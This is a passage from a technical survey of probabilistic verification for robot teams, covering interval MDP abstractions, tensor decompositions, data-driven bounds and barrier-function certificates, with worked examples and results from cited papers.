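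$$m-\alpha_r\;\ge\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta_r}{\delta_r}}.$$

Suppose at least 30% of the robots must be in the target with probability 0.9, and each gets there independently with probability $p$. The condition then requires $p\ge0.72$ for ten robots, 0.45 for a hundred and 0.345 for a thousand. The condition is cautious because it holds for any distribution of the number of robots in the target with the same mean and variance. For a hundred independent robots, $p=0.36$ would be enough.

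The equations for the mean and the variance are exact if the robots ignore how the team is spread out. Otherwise the equations are approximations, and a rigorous guarantee needs proven bounds on the approximation errors. Fu and Dubey's theorem includes such bounds, but their experiments report margins only for the approximate conditions.

In the first experiment, robots on a $6\times6$ grid cross a wall with three openings, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. At least 30% of the team must reach the targets with probability 0.9, and each opening may hold more than 30% of the team with probability at most 0.4 at any step. Fu and Dubey ran 500 simulations for each team size and recorded how often the worst opening was over its limit:

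| Robots | Plan based on averages only | Plan that allows for variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | no plan met the conditions |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The plan that allows for variance earned a reward within 5% of the averages-only plan's. A second experiment scheduled charging for up to 200 electric vehicles, of which at most half could charge fast at once. The averages-only plan broke this limit in about half the runs at its worst step, and the plan that allows for variance did so in at most 8% of runs for fleets of 50 or more.

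These guarantees hold for each time step separately. If the probability of breaking the limit can be as high as 0.1 at each of 20 steps, the union bound does not rule out a violation in every run.

This approach does not enforce collision avoidance between individual robots. In the grid experiment, 30 of 100 robots may stand in the same cell without violating any constraint. That makes sense if each cell is a large zone in which the robots avoid one another by other means. Their avoidance manoeuvres must not change how they move between zones, however, because the model assumes that crowding has no effect on motion. Fu and Dubey also leave noise that affects all robots at once, such as a shared gust, to future work. With such noise, the variance no longer shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, and adding robots doesn't make the fractions reliable.

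The number of robots may be unknown when engineers design the system. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, use an abstraction based on counting agents to check a property for teams of every size at once. They built their procedure on PRISM, and it cannot decide every case because the general problem is undecidable.

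## Finite models of continuous motion

The pair sums in the previous section keep the joint model small, but each term still comes from a model with finitely many states, while a real robot's position and velocity vary continuously. Rounding them to a grid and running the recursion, as Ding and colleagues did for two aircraft, gives an approximation with an unknown error. A finite abstraction is a finite model built so that a bound computed on it also holds for the continuous robot.

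### Cells and inputs

The construction divides the robot's operating region into cells, usually boxes. For a cart on a track, each cell is an interval of positions. A robot that moves in a plane and has momentum needs four coordinates, two for position and two for velocity, so dividing each coordinate into 30 intervals gives $30^4=810{,}000$ cells. Everything outside the region is a single extra cell that counts as unsafe.

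The finite model also needs a finite list of actions. Most methods choose a few representative commands, such as three speeds and three steering rates. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each action stand for a small ball of inputs. While the robot runs, a second controller picks the best input in the ball, for example the one that uses the least energy. The guarantee still holds because the transition bounds cover every input in the ball, but this makes the bounds wider and slightly lowers the guaranteed probability.

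### One transition worked out

Suppose a cart moves along a platform 3 metres long and must reach the last metre within two steps without going over either end. Each step moves it forward 1 metre, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The platform is divided into three 1-metre cells.

From position $x$ in the first cell, the cart's next position has mean $x+1$, which lies between 1 and 2. Its probability of landing in the middle cell is

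$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2-(x+1)}{0.5}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-(x+1)}{0.5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is highest when the mean is in the centre of the middle cell ($x=0.5$), at 0.6827. It is lowest when the mean is on either border of that cell ($x=0$ or $x=1$), at 0.4772. So wherever the cart is in the first cell, it lands in the middle cell with a probability between 0.4772 and 0.6827. The same calculation for every outcome gives the first two columns of numbers:

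| The cart ends up | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Value with one step left | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the near end | 0.0000 | 0.0228 | 0 | 0.0228 |
| In the first cell | 0.0227 | 0.4772 | 0.0227 | 0.4545 |
| In the middle cell | 0.4772 | 0.6827 | 0.4772 | 0.4772 |
| In the target cell | 0.0227 | 0.4772 | 1 | 0.0227 |
| Over the far end | 0.0000 | 0.0228 | 0 | 0.0228 |

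### The interval MDP and its worst case

An interval MDP stores a lower and an upper bound for every transition. For cells $s$ and $t$ and action $a$, the bounds are

$$\underline P(t\mid s,a)=\min_{x\in s}T(t\mid x,a),\qquad \overline P(t\mid s,a)=\max_{x\in s}T(t\mid x,a),$$

where $T(t\mid x,a)$ is the probability that the real robot moves from the point $x$ into cell $t$. A distribution over next cells is feasible if every entry lies within its bounds and the entries add up to 1. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, describe the model as a contest between a policy, which picks actions, and "nature", which picks a feasible distribution after each action.

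Robust value iteration is the backward recursion with this opponent added. For cells that are safe and not in the target,

$$V_k(s)=\max_a\;\min_{\gamma\in\Gamma_{s,a}}\;\sum_t\gamma(t)\,V_{k-1}(t),$$

where $\Gamma_{s,a}$ is the set of feasible distributions.

The inner minimum is a linear program that can be solved by sorting the next cells by value. Each next cell first gets its lowest probability. The remaining probability then goes to the cells in order of increasing value, filling each to its upper bound before moving to the next. In the cart example, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.5227, which leaves 0.4773 to distribute. Both ends of the platform have value 0, so they fill up first, to 0.0228 each. The first cell, with value 0.0227, gets the rest. The last column of the table shows the resulting probabilities. Multiplying them by the values and summing gives $V_2=0.261$ for the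 first cell.

### Why the result is a sound lower bound

Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the real robot succeeds from point $x$ with $k$ steps left when it applies the action computed for whichever cell it is in. The claim is that $p_k(x)\ge V_k(s)$ for every $x$ in cell $s$.

With no steps left, $V_0(s)$ is 1 only for cells that lie wholly inside the target, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds with $k-1$ steps left. Then, for a point $x$ in a safe cell outside the target,

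$$p_k(x)\;\ge\;\sum_t T(t\mid x,a)\,V_{k-1}(t)\;\ge\;\min_{\gamma\in\Gamma_{s,a}}\sum_t\gamma(t)\,V_{k-1}(t)\;=\;V_k(s).$$

The first inequality uses the claim for every point where the robot may land. The second holds because the robot's real distribution over next cells is feasible, since the intervals cover every point of the cell. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) proves the corresponding theorem and includes an upper bound, which comes from choosing the feasible distributions that are best for the robot.

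The robot's motion generally isn't a Markov process on the cells, and the proof doesn't require it to be. The robot's position within a cell depends on how it got there, so its true transition probabilities can differ from one visit to the next. Nature may choose a new distribution at every visit, so the minimum over nature's choices covers this case.

The same freedom makes the bound loose. After the first step, the recursion in effect moves the cart to the worst point of whichever cell it has reached. Smaller cells limit the damage:

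| Start position | Bound with 1 m cells | Bound with 0.5 m cells | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.261 | 0.307 | 0.436 |
| 0.5 m | 0.261 | 0.495 | 0.629 |

The 0.5-metre grid keeps the last metre as a single target cell. Mathiesen and colleagues also find, on two larger benchmarks, that the average gap between the lower and upper bounds shrinks as the grid gets finer.

### Cells that touch the collision set

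A cell that only partly overlaps an obstacle must still count as unsafe, and a cell that only partly overlaps the target must not count as part of the target. Otherwise the finite model would count some of the robot's failures as successes, and the induction would fail at its first step.

For a team, the rule applies to pairs of cells. A joint cell is unsafe if any point of one robot's cell is closer than the safe distance to any point of the other's. If the safe distance is 1 metre and the cells are 0.5-metre squares, two cells that are two columns and two rows apart have corners 0.71 metres from each other, so the pair is unsafe, even though the robots in those cells may be as much as 2.1 metres apart. With 0.1-metre cells, robots in an unsafe pair are never more than 1.3 metres apart.

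The rule can close a passage in the model. A gap of 0.9 metres between two shelves may contain no complete cell of a 0.5-metre grid, depending on where the grid lines fall. The model then has no route through the gap, and the lower bound may be 0 even for a robot that gets through easily. Lining up the grid with the shelves avoids this. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (Wang, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2026) uses this alignment for the regions in its tests. A grid of boxes cannot line up with a circular safe distance between two moving robots, however.

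### Subtracting an error at every step

Older abstractions use an ordinary MDP and account for the error separately. They represent each cell by one point, such as its centre. If the next-state distributions from that point and from any other point in the cell assign probabilities that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ to any event, then the success probabilities of the finite model and the robot differ by at most $T\varepsilon$ after $T$ steps. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) lists both this kind of guarantee and lower or upper bounds on the real probability.

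For the cart with 1-metre cells, the representative points give a success probability of 0.648 from the first cell. However, the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.383 per step, so subtracting the two-step error of 0.766 leaves only the trivial lower bound of zero. To keep the total error at 0.05 over 20 steps, the cells would have to be about 6 millimetres wide. In an interval MDP, uncertainty about the transition probabilities lowers the bound only where it affects the outcome. If all the cells that the robot might enter next have value 1, for example, even wide intervals do not lower the bound.

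Interval methods have less of an advantage over ordinary MDPs when memory is the limit. Mathiesen and colleagues ran their interval method and SySCoRe, a tool that uses ordinary MDPs, on a car-parking problem with two coordinates and 100 steps. With 2,500 cells each, the gap between the upper and lower bounds averaged 0.020 for the interval method and 0.265 for SySCoRe. But SySCoRe stores far less per cell, and with 360,000 cells it used 115 MB and reached a gap of 0.006, while the interval method used 280 MB for a gap of 0.011. SySCoRe builds grids only for systems with two coordinates, so this advantage doesn't extend to teams.

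### Tighter than intervals

In the cart's worst distribution, the cart goes over each end with probability 0.0228, a total of 0.0455. From any real start position, the total is at most 0.0228, because a cart that starts close to one end is far from the other. Separate intervals for the two ends can't express this limit, but an additional interval for "over either end" can.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) adds such bounds for arbitrary clusters of cells, which may overlap. For the cart, the extra bound raises the result only from 0.2608 to 0.2613 because falls are rare. The error is bigger in the paper's own example, where the noise lies in one of five equally likely ranges, and one of these always carries the system into one of two neighbouring cells. Neither cell is certain to be the one reached, so each has a lower bound of 0. An interval MDP therefore allows both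 to have probability 0, although the system lands in one of them with probability at least 0.2.

They also propose a simpler model. It divides the noise into ranges $c$ with known probabilities $P(c)$ and computes the set of places that the robot can reach from the cell with noise in each range. Nature can then choose only among the cells that this set touches, so one step of the recursion for an action $a$ is

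$$\sum_{c}P(c)\;\min\{V_{k-1}(t): t\ \text{touches}\ \mathrm{Reach}(s,a,c)\}.$$

The method requires neither sorting nor a linear program. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and noise ranges, its bounds are at least as tight as those from intervals with any choice of clusters. The method must compute or overestimate the reachable sets, and too large an overestimate can remove this advantage.

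### Three robots, a billion joint cells

Suppose three robots have 1,000 cells each, so the team has a billion joint cells. How much a computer must store depends on how much structure the method uses. The table counts numbers per action, at 8 bytes each:

| What is stored | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds for every pair of joint cells | $2\times10^{18}$ | 16 exabytes |
| For every joint cell, bounds on each robot's next cell | $6\times10^{12}$ | 48 terabytes |
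| For every robot, bounds on its next cell from its own cell | $6\times10^{6}$ | 48 megabytes |
| The value function for one step | $10^{9}$ | 8 gigabytes |

The second row requires only independent noise, so it covers robots that react to or push one another. Mathiesen and colleagues store transitions this way, coordinate by coordinate. The third row also requires each robot's motion to depend only on its own state and command. The value function doesn't shrink in either case, because whether A's position is good depends on where B is.

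Storing the bounds separately also changes the worst case. Multiplying the robots' intervals to get joint intervals is sound, but it admits joint distributions that no combination of independent robots produces. The passage example shows how much this costs. Suppose each robot's attempts to advance succeed with a probability that is known only to lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Three steps are left, A is in the shared cell, and B enters behind it:

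| How nature may choose | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| One probability for A and one for B | 0.812 |
| B's probability after seeing whether A got out | 0.803 |
| Any joint distribution within the multiplied intervals | 0.801 |

With the probability fixed at 0.9, the value was 0.882.

The first calculation is exact but hard in general, because the sum contains products of the unknown probabilities, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore use the second. They fix where all robots but the last have landed, find the last robot's worst distribution by sorting, and repeat for the other robots in turn. They prove the result is a sound lower bound and never worse than the one from multiplied intervals. On a four-coordinate model of a building's heating system, it raised the average lower bound from 0.090 to 0.263 with the same cells.

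### Storing the value function as a sum of products

A billion values take less space if they have a pattern. A tensor method writes the value function as

$$V(s_1,s_2,s_3)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}v_r^1(s_1)\,v_r^2(s_2)\,v_r^3(s_3),$$

where each factor depends on one robot only. Every term then needs 3,000 numbers for three robots with 1,000 cells, so a sum of 1,000 terms takes 3 million numbers instead of a billion.

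For some tasks, the recursion produces such sums directly. *Unraveling tensor structures in correct-by-design controller synthesis* (Wang, Sun and Haesaert, 2025) showed that if the robots move independently, the terms form a tree, with one branch for each sequence of events that completes the task, such as "B arrives, then A arrives". *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to continuous motion, using a model that subtracts a fixed error at every step. The 2026 method replaces that error with intervals. It finds the worst distribution separately for each robot and each branch, so no step of the computation uses the joint state. Since every term is at least 0, dropping small branches to save memory also leaves a sound lower bound.

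The robots' policies are nearly local. Each robot chooses actions based on its own state and a shared record of which parts of the task the team has completed, so the robots need to communicate only when that record changes.

In the main test, two drones in a plane had to reach their zones in a fixed order within 30 steps, without entering a forbidden region on the way. Wang and colleagues treat each drone's two coordinates as separate agents, so their "four-agent" benchmark has two drones, described by position alone. The last column gives the share of 2,000 simulated runs that succeeded:

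| Method | Joint cells | Memory | Time | Average lower bound | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor tree with intervals | $1.7\times10^{11}$ | 87 MB | 130 s | 0.414 | 45% |
| Tensor tree with a fixed error per step | $1.7\times10^{11}$ | 45 MB | 4 s | 0.072 | 44% |
| Joint value function with intervals | $1.6\times10^{5}$ | 17 GB | 47 hours | 0.027 | 56% |

The tensor tree's bound is close to the simulated success rate, which is rare for methods of this kind. The joint method has the best policy because it lets each coordinate respond to the others, but its guarantee is by far the weakest. The same trade-off appears in a smaller parking problem, where the joint methods guarantee up to 0.82 and the tensor tree guarantees no more than 0.65, even on its finest grid.

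The drones in this test are allowed to collide. The method requires every condition to be built from conditions on single robots, such as "A is in zone 1", and Wang and colleagues note that it can encode collision avoidance only conservatively. Any method that represents collision avoidance exactly as a sum of products of single-robot terms faces a similar difficulty. For two robots with 1,000 cells each, the sum needs at least 1,000 terms, because the table that is 0 where the robots share a cell and 1 elsewhere has full rank.

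Coarse zones require less computation. The condition "not both in the passage" is the sum of two products, "A is outside" and "A is inside and B is outside". But the tree may branch on this condition at every step, which can produce a million sequences in 20 steps. With zones, two robots also cannot share an area large enough for both.

### Learning the intervals from data

All these calculations require the engineer to know the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise. Without that knowledge, the bounds have to come from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) groups the guarantees for such methods by whether they rest on statistics, on limits to how fast the dynamics change, or on known structure in the system.

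Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, combine all three. Their method needs independent noise in each coordinate and a known Lipschitz constant for each, which limits how far apart two next states can be if the robot starts from nearby states with the same noise. For each cell and action, it works as follows:

1. Collect the recorded transitions that start in the cell and use an input close to the action's.
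2. Widen each recorded next state into a box, using the Lipschitz constants, so that the box contains the next state from every point of the cell under the same noise.
3. For each coordinate, count the boxes that lie wholly inside a given interval and the boxes that touch it.
4. Turn the first count into a lower bound on the probability of landing in that interval and the second into an upper bound, using Clopper–Pearson confidence limits, which are exact for counts of independent successes.

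The confidence level must hold for all the bounds at once. If the model may be wrong with probability 0.05, the union bound divides that 0.05 among the individual bounds. In their largest example, with 810,000 cells and 9 inputs, each bound then has an error probability of about $3\times10^{-11}$. Storing the transitions coordinate by coordinate also leaves fewer bounds to estimate, so by Hoeffding's inequality the same precision takes about a quarter fewer samples than it would with bounds for every pair of cells.

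With at least 95% confidence over the data, all the intervals are correct. If they are, the robot succeeds with at least the computed probability under every policy, so the engineer can choose the policy using the same data without weakening the guarantee.

Nazeri and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that learns a flat interval MDP, on five simulated systems at 95% confidence. These are the results for the two largest systems:

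| System | Samples per cell and input | Lower bound, flat | Lower bound, factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle avoiding a wall, 125,000 cells | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.268 |
| | 5,000 | 0.563 | 0.760 |
| | 25,000 | 0.861 | 0.922 |
| Planar robot with friction, 810,000 cells | 1,000 | out of memory | 0.502 |
| | 25,000 | out of memory | 0.868 |

The largest improvement is 25 percentage points in the abstract but 26.7 in the first row. The advantage shrinks with more data, and with 25,000 samples it was below 2 points on the three smaller systems. The planar robot's model took 3.4 GB instead of 80 GB.

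The bounds are weak with little data partly because the method can't rule out events that don't appear in the samples. If none of 1,000 samples came near the edge of the grid, the upper bound on the probability of leaving it in one step is still about 0.024. If nature chose this probability at each of 20 steps, the robot would leave the grid with probability 0.38. With 25,000 samples, the bound falls to about 0.001. Bahmani and colleagues show that such intervals, with a lower limit of 0 and a positive upper limit, also make it harder to verify requirements without a deadline, because nature can then choose which transitions exist.

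This much data would be hard to collect outside a simulator. For the planar robot, 25,000 samples for each of 7.3 million pairs of cell and input make about 180 billion transitions. At one transition per second, a real robot would need almost 5,800 years to record them. The guarantee also depends on the Lipschitz constants, and a constant that is too small can make the bound wrong without any sign of the error in the data.

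### How far this is from a team

The largest system that Mathiesen and colleagues solved has seven coordinates and 2.1 million cells. Their method needed 2.3 GB for it, where a flat interval MDP would need about 70 TB. The average guaranteed probability of staying safe for 10 steps was 0.952, and the computation took nearly four hours. But this system has no inputs, so there was no policy to find. It also has only eight cells per coordinate. In a warehouse 20 metres wide, eight cells would each be 2.5 metres wide, too coarse to tell whether two robots are a metre apart. Their largest system with inputs, a cart that balances a pole, had 192,000 cells and an average guaranteed probability of 0.004.

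In the planar robot problem that Nazeri and colleagues solved, motion along one axis doesn't affect motion along the other. The problem is therefore mathematically equivalent to one with two carts on separate tracks that must both be in their targets at the same time. The carts can't collide, so the example leaves out collision avoidance, the hardest part of the team problem.

Two planar robots with position and velocity have eight coordinates. At 30 intervals per coordinate, they have 656 billion joint cells, so even the pair models that the union bound needs are too large at this resolution. If low-level controllers make velocity irrelevant at the scale of a time step, position alone may be enough. A pair of robots on a $32\times32$ grid then has about a million joint cells, half the size of the seven-coordinate model. The proof must then also cover the error from omitting velocity, for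 instance by widening the intervals. For robots whose momentum matters, certificates avoid the grid in principle, since they bound the probability with a single function of the continuous state.

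## Certificates that prove a lower bound

If only safety matters, a certificate is a function that assigns each state a danger level. The function is never negative, is low where the robots start, and is at least 1 wherever they have failed. Its expected value after the next step never exceeds its current value. If its value is 0.05 at the start, the probability that the robots ever fail is at most 0.05. Finding such a function can be hard, but checking one only requires proving a few inequalities over the continuous state space.

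### Why a low start limits the risk

Let $B$ be such a function, and freeze each run at the first step where $B$ reaches 1. A frozen run keeps its value, so the average of $B$ over all runs still never rises. After $t$ steps, each frozen run contributes at least 1 to this average and every other run contributes at least 0. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{frozen by step } t]\;\le\;\mathbb E[B(x^t)]\;\le\;B(x^0).$$

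The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$, so the bound holds for all time. A random quantity is a supermartingale if its average next value never exceeds its present value. Jean Ville published this bound for supermartingales in 1939. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas used it to certify the safety of random systems in 2007, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*.

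The passage example has a certificate that can be checked by hand. Suppose there is no deadline and the second robot always enters right behind the first. Let $B$ be 1 in a collision, $1/11$ until a robot leaves the shared cell, and 0 after that. With the leader in the cell and the follower at its start, the next step brings a collision with probability 0.09 and leaves both robots where they are with probability 0.01. The average next value of $B$ is $0.09+0.01/11=1/11$, the same as its current value. So the robots collide with probability at most $1/11$, or about 0.091, and here the bound is exact.

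In most continuous problems, it is hard to find a useful function that never rises on average. A barrier function may rise a little. It needs constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that

$$B\ge 0 \text{ everywhere},\qquad B\ge 1 \text{ on unsafe states},\qquad B\le\alpha \text{ on start states},$$

$$\mathbb E[B(x')\mid x]\le B(x)+\beta \text{ on safe states},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The average over the frozen runs now starts at $\alpha$ or less and rises by at most $\beta$ per step. The probability of failing within $T$ steps is therefore at most $\alpha+\beta T$, the starting level plus the drift times the horizon.

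Suppose gusts move a hovering drone along one axis by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1 metres per step, and the drone doesn't correct for them. It must stay within 1 metre of its start for ten steps. The function $B(x)=x^2$ starts at 0 and rises by $0.1^2=0.01$ per step on average, so the drone fails with probability at most 0.1. The true probability is about 0.002, so the bound is sound but about fifty times too high.

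A function that also depends on the number of steps left, $i$, does much better:

$$B(x,i)=e^{i/2}\,\frac{\cosh(10x)}{\cosh(10)}.$$

$B$ is at least 1 whenever the drone is a metre or more from its start. For Gaussian gusts of this size, the average of $\cosh(10x)$ grows by a factor of $e^{1/2}$ per step, and the term $e^{i/2}$ shrinks by the same factor, so $B$ doesn't rise on average. At the start $B(0,10)=0.0135$, so the bound falls from 10% to 1.35%.

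### Making the robots arrive

A robot that never moves satisfies every condition above and never arrives. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added a condition that forces progress. Their reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function $V$ with these properties, for some $\varepsilon>0$:

- $V\ge 0$ everywhere
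- $V\le 1$ on start states
- $V\ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ on unsafe states
- $\mathbb E[V(x')\mid x]\le V(x)-\varepsilon$ at every state outside the target where $V(x)\le\frac1{1-p}$

If such a function exists, the system reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least $p$.

To prove this, we freeze each run when it reaches the target or when $V$ reaches $\frac1{1-p}$. By Ville's inequality, $V$ reaches that level with probability at most $1-p$. At each step, the average of $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ times the fraction of runs not yet frozen. This average starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so the average number of steps before a run freezes is at most $1/\varepsilon$. A run therefore freezes eventually with probability 1, and if it freezes without $V$ reaching $\frac1{1-p}$, it must have reached the target.

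Requiring a strict decrease lowers the bound slightly. In the passage, we can add 0.001 times the expected number of steps until the run ends to the earlier function. The sum falls by exactly 0.001 per step on average and starts at $0.0909+0.0032=0.0941$. Dividing it by 0.0941 gives a reach-avoid supermartingale with $p=0.906$, compared with the true probability of 0.909.

Now take a cart that must dock at position 0 or below. It starts at 2 metres, and there is a shelf behind it at 4 metres. Each step moves it 0.2 metres towards the dock on average, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.4 metres. Try $V(x)=e^{\theta(x-2)}$, which is 1 at the start. One step multiplies its average by

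$$e^{-0.2\,\theta+0.08\,\theta^2},$$

which is below 1 for any $\theta$ between 0 and 2.5. With $\theta=2$ the factor is 0.923, and $V$ at the shelf is $e^4=54.6$, so $p=1-1/54.6=0.982$. Outside the dock $V$ is at least $e^{-4}$, so the decrease is at least $\varepsilon=0.077\times0.0183=0.0014$. The true probability is about 0.996.

This guarantee has no deadline. The decrease of 0.0014 only proves that the average run ends within about 710 steps, although the cart usually needs about ten. Combining two functions gives a guarantee with a deadline. With $\theta=2.5$, the first function never rises on average, so the cart hits the shelf with probability at most $e^{-5}=0.0067$. The second function, $e^{1.25x}$, bounds the probability of missing the deadline. It starts at $e^{2.5}$, stays above 1 until the cart docks, and shrinks on average by a factor of $e^{-0.125}$ per step. After 60 steps,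 the cart is still on its way with probability at most $e^{2.5-7.5}=0.0067$. So it docks safely within 60 steps with probability at least 0.986.

### When a certificate has to exist

If a search finds no certificate, the robots may be unsafe, or the conditions may be too strict for a safe team. Cao and colleagues compared how strict five sets of conditions are. The strictest set uses one function for safety and another for arrival, and requires the safety function not to rise on average even inside the target. These conditions therefore bound the probability of staying safe forever. With Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, every robot eventually leaves the safe set, so these conditions cannot certify any robot, even one that always completes its task first.

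The most useful conditions bound the success probability directly. They need a bounded function $v$ and a discount factor $\gamma<1$ such that $v\ge p$ on start states, $v\le1$ on the target, $v\le 0$ on unsafe states, and $v(x)\le\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(x')\mid x]$ on the remaining safe states. Applying the last inequality step by step until the run ends, at a random step $\tau$, gives

$$v(x^0)\;\le\;\mathbb E\bigl[\gamma^{\tau}\,\mathbf 1[\text{success}]\bigr]\;\le\;\Pr[\text{success}].$$

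Runs that never end add nothing, because $\gamma^t$ shrinks to 0 while $v$ stays bounded.

The middle expression, as a function of the start state, satisfies all the conditions and approaches the true success probability as $\gamma$ approaches 1. So if the true probability from a start state is above $p$, some $\gamma$ and $v$ prove it. Cao and colleagues also show that if the discounted inequality only has to hold where $v\ge0$, every reach-avoid supermartingale $V$ gives such a certificate through $v=1-(1-p)V$.

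This function can have jumps, which makes it hard to approximate. The earlier converse result for sets of start states only guarantees a certificate that may also have jumps. In *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, Xue (2026) proves that a continuous certificate, and even a polynomial one, exists whenever the true probability is above $p$ at every state in a compact set of start states.

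Xue's theorem assumes noise spread out enough that the next state has only a tiny probability of falling in any region of tiny volume. This excludes a common robot model in which gusts disturb the velocity and the next position is exactly the current position plus velocity times the time step. In that model, the possible next states from any given state lie on a sheet with no volume.

Xue states the theorem for a version of the conditions with an extra constant $\beta$, taken from earlier work on deadlines, but the constant isn't needed. If $\tilde v$ satisfies that version, then

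$$v=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\tilde v+\beta}{1-\gamma+\beta}$$

satisfies the simpler conditions above with the same $\gamma$ and the same $p$. This $v$ is continuous if $\tilde v$ is, and polynomial if $\tilde v$ is.

### Searching among polynomials

A computer can search for a certificate of a fixed form by adjusting its coefficients. If polynomials describe the certificate, the motion and the sets, each condition requires some polynomial to be non-negative on a region. Writing a polynomial as a sum of squares proves that it is non-negative everywhere. For instance, $x^2-2x+2=(x-1)^2+1$ is never negative. For a region where $g(x)\ge0$, it is enough to write the polynomial as $\sigma_0+\sigma_1 g$, where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are sums of squares. Finding such expressions is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that can be solved with standard software.

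The problem stays convex only if the unknown coefficients appear linearly. The discounted conditions meet this requirement once $\gamma$ is fixed, and barrier functions always meet it. The reach-avoid supermartingale doesn't, because the region where it must decrease depends on the unknown function. Searching for a controller at the same time also makes the problem nonlinear, because the controller's coefficients multiply the certificate's.

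Xue tested this on two systems with two coordinates each. For the first, the program proved a success probability of at least 0.83, and the lowest frequency in simulations from sampled start states was 0.8445. For the second, it proved at least 0.55, and the lowest simulated frequency was 0.5815. The proofs hold up to numerical error in the solver.

The choice of $\gamma$ mattered more than the degree. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first system passed none of the tested thresholds, the lowest of which was 0.70. With $\gamma=0.9999$, it passed 0.80 at degree 10 and 0.83 at degree 16. Runs of this system take around 80 steps, so discounting scales the bound by roughly $\gamma^{80}$. With $\gamma=0.9$ this factor is 0.0002, so even a perfect system would get a useless bound. With $\gamma=0.999$ it is 0.92, which limits the bound to about 0.78.

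The size of the program is a bigger problem for teams. The matrix for a sum of squares of degree 16 has 45 rows for two coordinates, 495 for four and 12,870 for eight. A pair of planar robots with momentum has eight coordinates, so every condition needs at least one matrix of the largest size, with 83 million distinct entries.

### Training and checking neural networks

Neural networks can represent functions that low-degree polynomials can't, and they work for motion that isn't polynomial. Žikelić and colleagues train two networks, one for the controller and one for $V$. Their algorithm alternates between a learner and a checker:

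1. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite set of states, estimating the average next value from samples of the noise.
2. The checker tries to prove the conditions for every state.
3. If it finds a state where its test fails, it adds that state to the learner's set and refines the grid, and the learner trains again.

The algorithm either returns a proven probability or runs out of time, which proves nothing either way.

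The checker can only test finitely many points, so it must show that nothing goes wrong between them. Let every state lie within distance $\tau$ of a grid point. Let $L_V$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ be the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the controller and the motion. Moving from the grid point to a nearby state changes $V$ by at most $L_V\tau$. It changes the command by at most $L_\pi\tau$ and the next state by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, so the next value of $V$ changes by at most $L_VL_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The checker therefore demands a decrease of more than

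$$\tau K,\qquad K=L_V\bigl(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\bigr)$$

at every grid point where the condition could apply, and the decrease then holds everywhere. For the average next value itself, it splits the noise into ranges, bounds $V$ over each range and weights the bounds by their probabilities.

This takes a lot of computation. Suppose $L_V=5$, $L_f=1$ and $L_\pi=2$, so that $K=20$, and suppose the network's output decreases by 0.01 per step. Then $\tau$ must be below 0.0005, which requires a grid of about 16 million points on a square with sides of length 2. With four coordinates instead of two, the grid has about $4\times10^{15}$ points. Žikelić and colleagues penalise large Lipschitz constants during training so that coarser grids are enough.

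The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on three tasks, with a time limit of three hours. The method proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for an agent that has to pass two obstacles. An earlier method, which certifies arrival first and considers safety only afterwards, proved 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and gave no result on the third. With a fifth of the usual pre-training, the algorithm could not certify the fixed controller on any task. When it could also adjust the controller, it still failed on the pendulum but proved 96.7% and 80.9% on the other two tasks.

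Cao and colleagues compared polynomial and neural searches on four two-dimensional systems. Polynomials were better wherever they applied. On two of the polynomial systems, the neural search found nothing, although it used very small networks and at most ten rounds. The polynomial method didn't apply to the one system with a sine in its motion, where networks with the discounted conditions proved a success probability of at least 0.6. For one system and a threshold of 0.8, the search for a reach-avoid supermartingale failed with two hidden layers of four units each but succeeded with two layers of eight.

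### A function for every step

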